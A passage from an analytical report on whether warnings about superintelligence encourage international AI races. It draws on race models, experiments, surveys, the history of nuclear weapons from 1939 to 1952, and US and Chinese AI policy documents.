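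Whether the danger claim discourages racing therefore depends on how much safer one country can make the world by slowing down on its own, which few warnings discuss. Tan assumes it can't make the world any safer, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can make it much safer. If the United States is ahead, it looks more like their leader than like one of Tan's players, but a country that believed its rival was about to overtake it would have less reason to think it resembled that leader.

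### How a rival's progress affects safety

States may also race with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety AI teams would give up to win. Each team in their model has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, from none to complete. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

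A team that succeeds gets 1, and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the power claim persuades a government that a rival with superintelligence would dominate it, e rises.

In a very simple model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows how able any team is, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ at 1, the chance is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. These figures are not forecasts, but enmity increases the danger in every version of the model the researchers tried.

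"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that knowledge of the teams' abilities can also increase the chance of disaster. In its model of two fully hostile teams, that chance rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own ability. If every team knows every team's ability, the winning team's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of hostility, up to complete safety. At full hostility, which the model sets at 1, a leader half a point ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one a tenth of a point ahead takes a tenth.

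In this model, believing that China is close behind is enough to make the United States careless when it leads, even if its view of the prize doesn't change. The result also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's wish for a healthy lead, but teams in the model get their abilities by chance at the start, so they don't have to hurry to build a lead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to states and added luck, so the state with the higher score only probably wins. They call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. This is separate from a decisive strategic advantage, which is about what the winner gets. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a few precautions then greatly raises the chance of winning. Open information is worse than secrecy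 only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it helps, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and have little reason to compete.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of false information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

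This is a good example of a false rivalry claim that officials believed. It explains the whole buildup less well, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning the claim was false. Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the first satellite launches as an example of a dangerous race between close rivals, although a satellite that failed to reach orbit did not endanger everyone.

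In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that choose in each period whether to use the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, use a weaker version that they may understand better, or wait and learn more. In the model, a shared disaster is always worse than losing, so the results don't cover a government that would prefer a shared disaster to losing.

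In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold off. Above 20 percent, both can wait. At higher enmity, it takes a greater risk to make them cautious. Warnings of danger can therefore encourage restraint, once the danger is great enough. But Stafford and colleagues point out that a partial improvement in safety can raise the overall risk by tempting states to use something they would otherwise have left alone. Warning of the danger while predicting that engineers will probably solve the problem might have the same effect.

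They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind still has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners, it will take risks that it would avoid if it caught up. A state hopelessly behind gives up. This is a problem for plans to keep China well behind the United States but still in the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is within certain limits.

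### What people do when they play the game

In the models, states choose by calculation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

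The researchers had expected players facing a higher maximum risk to be more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. The opponent's behavior mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The study's original plan did not include these analyses of opponents and position, so another experiment should check the findings.

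If officials behave the same way, the rivalry claim may speed up a race more than the danger claim slows it. But unlike states racing to superintelligence, each player in the experiment risked only their own winnings. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also puts the risk on the unsafe developer alone. A private risk should discourage recklessness more than a shared one, because it doesn't cancel out, so it is more surprising that raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect on the players. They were also responding to real odds in a game, not to a warning they might not believe.

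Surveys come closer to testing a warning. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement's sentence about making the risk a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in a 2024 survey. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and they could still want to build superintelligence before China does.

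*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and another backing a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Two of the three statements about bans specify a global ban, so respondents didn't have to consider whether their own country should stop if others carry on, a question a government can't avoid. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to that question by asking whether a country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty." An experiment could show one group a warning about extinction, another a warning about China and a third both, then ask each group about slowing down alone and slowing down with other countries.

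None of these studies does that with national officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, but a change between two years could have many causes, and local officials don't decide whether the United States races China. Ordinary people may also react differently from officials responsible for defending a country. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students, once they have fully grasped the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, first ask "Why are we still building this?", while a defense minister might first ask who else is building it.

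TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the simulation game Intelligence Rising. The 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The game was set up as a contest between countries, so it isn't surprising that the players competed, and a single session can't show whether they would have competed with a different briefing.

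*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis involving advanced AI. Such exercises could test the effect of warnings quite well if the organizers gave several groups of officials the same crisis and changed only what each group was told beforehand about the prize, the danger and the rival.

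## What warnings did in the making of nuclear weapons, 1939–1952

The early history of the atomic bomb is a rough substitute for an experiment on whether warnings about a technology's power push states to race for it. Between 1939 and 1952, scientists warned the American, British and Soviet governments about nuclear weapons, at first mostly to get the weapons built and later to get them controlled. Many of the private letters, reports and decrees are now public, so historians can often tell who read a warning and what they did next.

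### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. After the Berlin discovery, he and Albert Einstein decided to tell President Roosevelt about the idea.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* reprints their letter of August 2, 1939, which is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein thought a chain reaction almost certain but a bomb "much less certain." He wrote that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an airplane. He hinted at a rival, noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines and that physicists in Berlin were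 repeating American experiments. He did not suggest that the bomb might endanger the country that built it. He wanted someone to keep the government informed, secure a supply of uranium and find money for university laboratories, from private donors if possible.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, describes Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) as a call for a Manhattan Project, which is more than Einstein asked for and much more than he got. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt worried at first about the money, then agreed over breakfast the next day because he could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs. The claim about a German rival persuaded him almost at once. He appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and in February 1940 the government spent its first $6,000.

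The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was vital. The letter did lead to a committee, and Roosevelt believed that Germany was a rival, but for nearly two years American scientists kept telling the government that a bomb was remote. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely, even though he was trying to produce one. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences expected no bomb before 1945.

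### A British calculation

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, gave governments a reason to believe that an atomic bomb could be built. Many physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite.

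In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls called a uranium bomb "practically irresistible." No shelter would protect people from it, so they thought the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. They argued that Britain should therefore start work even if it never meant to attack anybody. They suspected that Britain might not want to use the bomb, because the radioactivity would kill large numbers of civilians.

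Frisch and Peierls wrote that they had no information that Germany was building a bomb. They suggested ways to find out, such as tracking German purchases of uranium. But they thought a plant for separating uranium isotopes could be small enough to escape attention, so finding nothing would not have reassured them much. They also understood the attention hazard, and asked the government to keep the memorandum secret because "any rumour" connecting isotope separation with a bomb might set a German scientist thinking.

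Frisch and Peierls's estimate that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235 was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, well over a hundred times as much. They had acknowledged that a larger critical size would make the work harder, and a more accurate estimate might have made the idea seem less urgent.

The British government asked a group of physicists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to check whether an atomic bomb could be built. In their report, they wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941). They now thought that 25 pounds of material would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. They expected "decisive results in the war." Even if the war ended first, they added, the effort would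 not be wasted, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. They wrote little about Germany except that it had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which they no longer thought very useful for a bomb.

Briggs locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Marcus Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this on a visit to Washington in August 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he then went to see Ernest Lawrence, the head of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, who helped get the message to Vannevar Bush, the director of the government's wartime research. Bush had already received a draft of the report through his London office.

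Bush's deputy, the Harvard president James Conant, had wanted to put uranium research aside until after the war, but in September he changed his mind. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him saying that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first." On October 9 Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to speed up the research but to consult him again before producing anything. A month later the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission explosives might become the dominant factor in military action within a few years. Roosevelt approved that report in January 1942, and in March he told Bush to push the whole project forward with attention to speed.

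Einstein and the MAUD Committee both wrote with Hitler in mind, but the committee's report, which contained a design, a cost estimate and a date, led to far more spending. The fall of France between the two warnings also contributed, as did Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which came between the academy's report and Roosevelt's later approval. But Roosevelt's October decision came two months before Pearl Harbor and followed directly from Bush's account of the committee's work. This is probably the clearest case in this history of a claim about a technology's power making a government speed up.

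### What Moscow knew and did not believe

The same British report reached Moscow in October 1941, and the Soviet government did nothing with it. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was driving toward Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was no help. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also distrusted his British spies because their information seemed too good. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that Beria suspected a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end.

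Victor Maslov, a Soviet physicist, had already tried to interest the government that February. He wrote in his letter to the People's Commissar of Defence (1941) that uranium could give airplanes an almost unlimited range and would very likely serve as a powerful explosive. He asked for a special laboratory, without success. He had described uranium's power without naming a rival, but that may not be why he failed, since leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticized the idea.

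The next warning came from Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving as a lieutenant. In 1942 he looked through some foreign journals and noticed that the articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to the website Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. American officials had stopped those articles to keep information from an enemy, but a physicist who knew the field could infer the secret work from their absence.

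Flerov probably gets too much credit. Holloway traces Stalin's decision to intelligence about German work on a bomb, which reached him by a different route. The order Stalin signed on September 28, 1942, was also modest. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive translation, it requires the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted whether he should spend time on this during the war. After reading the British report late that year, he told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

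The Soviet project stayed small anyway. An archivist's note to a 1944 letter from Kurchatov to Beria calls it "small-scale." In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. By then the spy Klaus Fuchs had described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and Soviet agents would soon report the approximate date of its first test. Stalin's government had a sound technical account of the weapon and strong evidence that other countries were building it. Yet in August 1945 it didn't know where it would get its uranium, because it had hardly searched for any.

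### The rival that wasn't racing

The German program that frightened the Americans was no larger, with about 1,000 people in all according to an estimate Holloway has seen. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, how much money he needed. Heisenberg asked for so little that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. According to Belfield, Germany did not go further because a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, because armaments factories needed the materials and workers, and because Heisenberg could not guarantee that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

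The last of these, the fear of setting the atmosphere on fire, is the closest the period came to a warning about loss of control, since such a fire would have killed the bomb's owner along with everyone else. Speer later recalled that Hitler disliked the idea, but there were also two practical objections, and there is little sign that the fear of a fire decided the matter. In the United States, Edward Teller raised the same possibility in 1942. The Americans took the danger seriously, and they continued work on the bomb after Hans Bethe calculated that such a fire would not sustain itself. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, which is partly why experts still disagree about it.

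A note to *The Manhattan Project* says the Americans had little reliable intelligence about German nuclear work until late in the war, when the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies and found that the work had never left the laboratory. Earlier reports were ambiguous. *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, quotes a wartime message that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared the results of success. The message also contained the advice to "hurry up," which probably worried people more than the news about Heisenberg reassured them.

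Belfield concludes that the scientists were mistaken about being in a race and that they mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, which he argues no government could easily have justified in peacetime. Einstein similarly said later that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

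The mistake was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had excellent physicists and had just discovered fission. Belfield's figure of a decade is harder to defend. Holloway emphasizes that physicists in several countries were following the same line of research, and that Britain decided to build a bomb in the late summer of 1941, before the United States did. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a paper Peierls had published to calculate a critical mass of ten kilograms before the German invasion interrupted them. Frisch and Peierls would presumably have done their calculations even if Einstein had never signed a letter. Belfield's claim is easier to defend if he means the whole effort by scientists to persuade governments, from Szilard to Oliphant and Lawrence. But a bomb would still have come without that effort, though nobody can now work out when.

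By late 1944 the Alsos mission had captured enough German papers to show that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, asked to leave because the threat of a German bomb had been his reason for being there. Almost nobody followed him. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many colleagues simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

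The government had its own reasons to continue the project. It had spent about $2 billion on it and was still at war with Japan. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, also expected the bomb to be useful in bargaining with the Soviet Union. Fear of Germany had started the work, but the work could now continue without it. This is a reason to doubt that a race to superintelligence would stop once the rival turned out not to be racing.

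### Calls for control

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had helped develop the plutonium process, signed a different kind of warning, the Franck Report. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize, chaired the group, which included Szilard. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, since the basic physics was widely known, and that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration." They thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. So they proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before anyone used it on a city.

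Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and left it with an aide. A few days later four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, told Stimson that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that President Truman read the report. Szilard then collected about 70 signatures for a petition to Truman, which also had no visible effect. The report's forecast was very good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, but it can't have pushed Truman into a race if he didn't read it.

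Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb before the United States used it, hoping both countries would treat it as a common threat. An advisory group chaired by Stimson eventually recommended a less ambitious approach, in which Truman would tell Stalin about the bomb and propose talks on handling it after the war. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway says he agreed with Bohr when he began his research but came to disagree. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, though some frankness at Potsdam might have reduced the damage the bomb did to relations between the two countries.

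### Stalin's answer to Hiroshima

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned Kurchatov's laboratory project into a crash program. In Soviet documents, the bomb was "Problem Number One." The war had killed about 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country, but in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official figures, over 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, roughly 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

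Stalin already knew a good deal about the American bomb before Hiroshima, but Holloway thinks he was shocked to see that it worked, that it was so destructive and that the Americans had used it. In an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway adds that the Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against them. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam remembered Stalin saying, after his exchange with Truman, that the Soviet bomb project must go faster or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement.

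Stalin doesn't seem to have expected the bomb to give either side complete dominance. He did not think an American attack was imminent, and he told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "people with weak nerves." A Wilson Center article argues that he wanted the bomb as a symbol of great-power status and was much less impressed by its military usefulness. That status is a smaller gain than a decisive strategic advantage, but he was willing to make enormous sacrifices for it.

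### One world or none

After Hiroshima, the scientists founded a federation, lobbied Congress and, in March 1946, published *One World or None*, a short book for the public with chapters by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what one such bomb would do to Manhattan. *One World or None* argued that there was no secret to keep and no adequate defense, so only international control could provide safety.

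Officials in Washington took this seriously for a while. In the same month, a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, published a plan that drew heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas. The group thought inspectors alone could never police a world in which every country ran its own nuclear plants, so it proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to national governments. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and time to respond.

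Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch opened on June 14, 1946, by offering "a choice between the quick and the dead," as Lewis-Jones quotes him. He kept the international authority but added sure punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and arranging controls afterward. On July 1, while the delegates were still talking, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll and invited Soviet observers to watch. The plan never got past the Security Council.

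Neither government was willing to move first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its program while the Americans kept their bombs, and the United States would have had to disarm trusting a Soviet promise. Belfield cites historical work that blames the failure to agree on American lack of interest as well as Stalin's distrust. Holloway is struck that the two governments held no substantive discussion about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. Stalin was building a bomb as fast as he could throughout this period, and it is hard to imagine terms that would have stopped him.

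But the campaign helped produce a serious official plan for restraint within a year of the first explosion. That counts against the idea that when scientists warn that a technology is dangerous, governments notice only its power. The plan failed because of what each side expected the other to do, much as Sears's theory would predict.

### Fear and armament

The historian Paul Boyer made the best-known case that the scientists' campaign backfired. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), a study of American culture in the first years after Hiroshima, he showed that the scientists used fear deliberately, hoping that frightened people would demand international control. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was a frightened man and wanted to frighten them too. When international control failed and relations with Moscow worsened, Boyer argued, the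 fear remained, and politicians could direct it at the Soviet Union. People who had learned that atomic war would be unbearable were ready to believe that only American superiority could prevent it.

This is the nearest historical parallel to the critics' complaint about AI, because the scientists asked for restraint and, on Boyer's account, made the public more willing to accept an arms race. That account is plausible for public feeling, but the dates fit poorly with it as an explanation of government policy. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, when the scientists' campaign was at its height, thirteen a year later, around 50 in 1948 and roughly 300 in 1950. Technical problems at the plutonium plants held production back for a time, but the large increase came with the Berlin blockade and the Soviet test, when the scientists' movement had lost most of its influence.

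Truman's officials would have feared Stalin without Urey's warnings. Boyer's evidence fits a weaker version of the critics' argument, in which the scientists' warnings made people more receptive to those who wanted more bombs for other reasons.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 29, 1949, came years before most American intelligence analysts expected it. Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, responded by urging a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by Oppenheimer.

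At the end of October 1949, all eight members present at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. They weren't sure the weapon would work, and they thought atomic bombs could do almost any military job. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They pointed out that the pledge would not depend entirely on trust, because American instruments could probably detect a test.

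The committee also answered the rivalry claim. The six argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, and that if Moscow used one, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They added that by holding back, the United States might set an example that limited the destructiveness of war.

Officials who favored building the hydrogen bomb knew of the warnings against it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that catastrophe would be nearly certain if the Russians got the weapon first, but that the United States would have a chance of saving itself if it did. Strauss told the president that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Acheson, by then secretary of state, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary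 to disarm "by example."

On January 31, 1950, Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson. Lilienthal, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, began to explain his doubts about developing a hydrogen bomb. According to an official who was present, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Days later the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on early ideas for the weapon at Los Alamos, had been spying for Moscow. In March Truman approved plans for production. The first full test, on November 1, 1952, released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

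The claim that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb seems to have settled the matter for Truman. He asked whether they could build it, but he doesn't seem to have asked how dangerous it would be if both countries had it. His advisers had read the warning and some agreed with it, so this wasn't quite selective hearing. Truman thought that the danger from a Soviet hydrogen bomb was greater than any danger he could reduce by holding back. The meeting lasted seven minutes, which suggests that he had made up his mind beforehand.

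This time the rival was real, since Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb by 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who had twice refused to join the atomic project, was drawn into the work. He later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted would have failed. But that doesn't mean Truman had to hurry. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still matched it before the delay did any harm. American atomic bombs would have deterred an attack in the meantime. Truman's advisers had reason to believe that the Soviet Union was trying to build a hydrogen bomb, but they did little to examine their further belief that coming second would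 be intolerable.

In 1952 Bush and Oppenheimer, as members of a State Department disarmament panel, urged delaying the November test so that the next president could seek an agreement to ban such tests. The administration went ahead. A partial ban on nuclear tests came eleven years later, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs.

### Why the weapons stayed

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist who builds on Sears's work, explains the failure of control differently. His 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* begins with the disagreement at the time about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Leading scientists and even many politicians called for international control or world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, governments had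 built alliances, armed services and strategies around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about what it will do.

Rendall also thinks nuclear weapons offer their owners a tempting tradeoff. Many people believe that the weapons make great wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence ever failed. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The risk is about 4 percent over a president's four-year term, but about 63 percent over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to people who cannot vote yet. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest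 problems. They saw it as a problem for the distant future and one they could do nothing about.

Rendall's account gives much less reason to blame the warnings. In his view, the scientists' problem was that too few powerful people believed them in time, and that the weapons then proved useful enough to keep. A more frightening campaign in 1946 might even have helped. He thinks the same pattern could appear with AI, because each new model might be profitable and only slightly risky, so developers would always be tempted to build one more. The parallel is weaker for a very fast intelligence explosion, which would leave no time for this pattern to develop.

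### Which argument the bomb supports

The warnings of 1939 to 1941 came from people who wanted their governments to build a bomb. Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD Committee wrote that it would be enormously powerful, that Germany might get it and that Britain should start work. Two governments did roughly what they urged within about two years. This is good evidence that experts can start a crash weapons program by telling officials that a decisive weapon is feasible and that an enemy may be building it, but little evidence that pleas for restraint have the same effect, because these men weren't making any. The closest parallel in the AI debate is Aschenbrenner's essay, not the extinction statement of 2023.

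The campaign for control is the better comparison for people who warn that AI could kill everyone. The Franck Report went almost unread, *One World or None* accompanied a real but unsuccessful attempt at an agreement, and Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee. None of these warnings clearly made an official want the weapon more. By the time the scientists asked for control, every government concerned already knew that the bomb worked, so officials could learn little about its power from the warnings. People who warn about superintelligence resemble Frisch and Peierls in describing something that does not exist yet, although their advice is closer to Franck's.

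Moscow would almost certainly have built the bomb without any warnings, though perhaps later. Holloway says the Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists who could have proceeded without the help of spies, but more slowly. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, and after 1945 he also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, although no one had warned him that these could end the world. Maslov's letter, Flerov's letter and the stolen British report together led to a small research project, which the bombing of Hiroshima turned into a program employing hundreds of thousands.

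The warnings did affect Moscow indirectly. If the British and émigré physicists hastened the American bomb, they also hastened Hiroshima and the decree Stalin issued in response. The pressure on Stalin came from a weapon that had been built and used, and the scientists' letters alone would not have created as much.

For nearly four years, Beria and Stalin had good evidence of what the bomb could do and who was building it, but they held back partly because they didn't believe it. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) account of his book, Holloway asks what might have happened if they had listened to their own spies instead of waiting for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They might have started looking for uranium in 1943 or 1944 and had a bomb a year or two sooner.

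## What American and Chinese AI policy documents say

Much of what historians know about Truman's and Stalin's decisions comes from letters and minutes that stayed private for years. Most of the record on AI consists of texts that governments chose to publish, knowing that legislators, companies and rivals would read them. These texts are still useful because their writers decided which parts of the warnings to include. The table shows whether each text contains the power claim, mentions loss of control and names a rival, and what it orders or proposes.

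| Text | Power claim | Loss of control | Rival | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Commission on AI, final report, March 2021 | Yes, economic and military | Briefly, as a need to keep more general AI aligned | China | Far more research money; a military ready for AI by 2025 |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Yes, for military uses | No | China | Licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking tools; a November 2026 rule adds remote access |
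| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Partly, through tests for harmful autonomous behavior | "Strategic competitors" | Faster government use of AI; voluntary tests of new models |
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | Yes | No | China | A program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Indirectly, through research on control | China | Fewer rules, more data centers, exports to allies |
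| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Partly, through science | No | None by name | A Department of Energy platform for AI in research |
| China's AI development plan, July 2017 | Partly, as competitiveness and security | No | "Developed countries" | Research programs and industry targets up to 2030 |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Only risks in general | None | Shared standards, risk assessment, help for poorer countries |
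| Party proposals for China's 2026–2030 plan, October 2025 | Partly, as industrial strength | No | None by name | AI throughout industry; better AI laws |

All six American texts contain at least part of the power claim, and four of them name China. Three discuss something close to loss of control, but none of the six treats it as a reason to stop. The critics would expect this pattern, but it would look much the same if their authors had never read a warning and simply wanted to beat China. How each text came to be written is therefore more informative than these counts.

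### What prompted the 2017 plan

In July 2017, China's State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which many Americans later cited as the start of the race. The plan calls AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and sets a goal of making China's core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It also lists dangers, including lost jobs and violations of privacy, and calls for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable." But it does not describe AI escaping its makers' control, and in Chinese technology policy "controllable" often means not dependent on foreign suppliers.

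AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 is more likely to have prompted China's AI plan than its defeat of Ke Jie in May 2017, which came too late. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in July 2017 that the Lee Sedol match had made a deep impression on politicians. Chinese commentators nevertheless call the Ke Jie match a "Sputnik moment," according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024).

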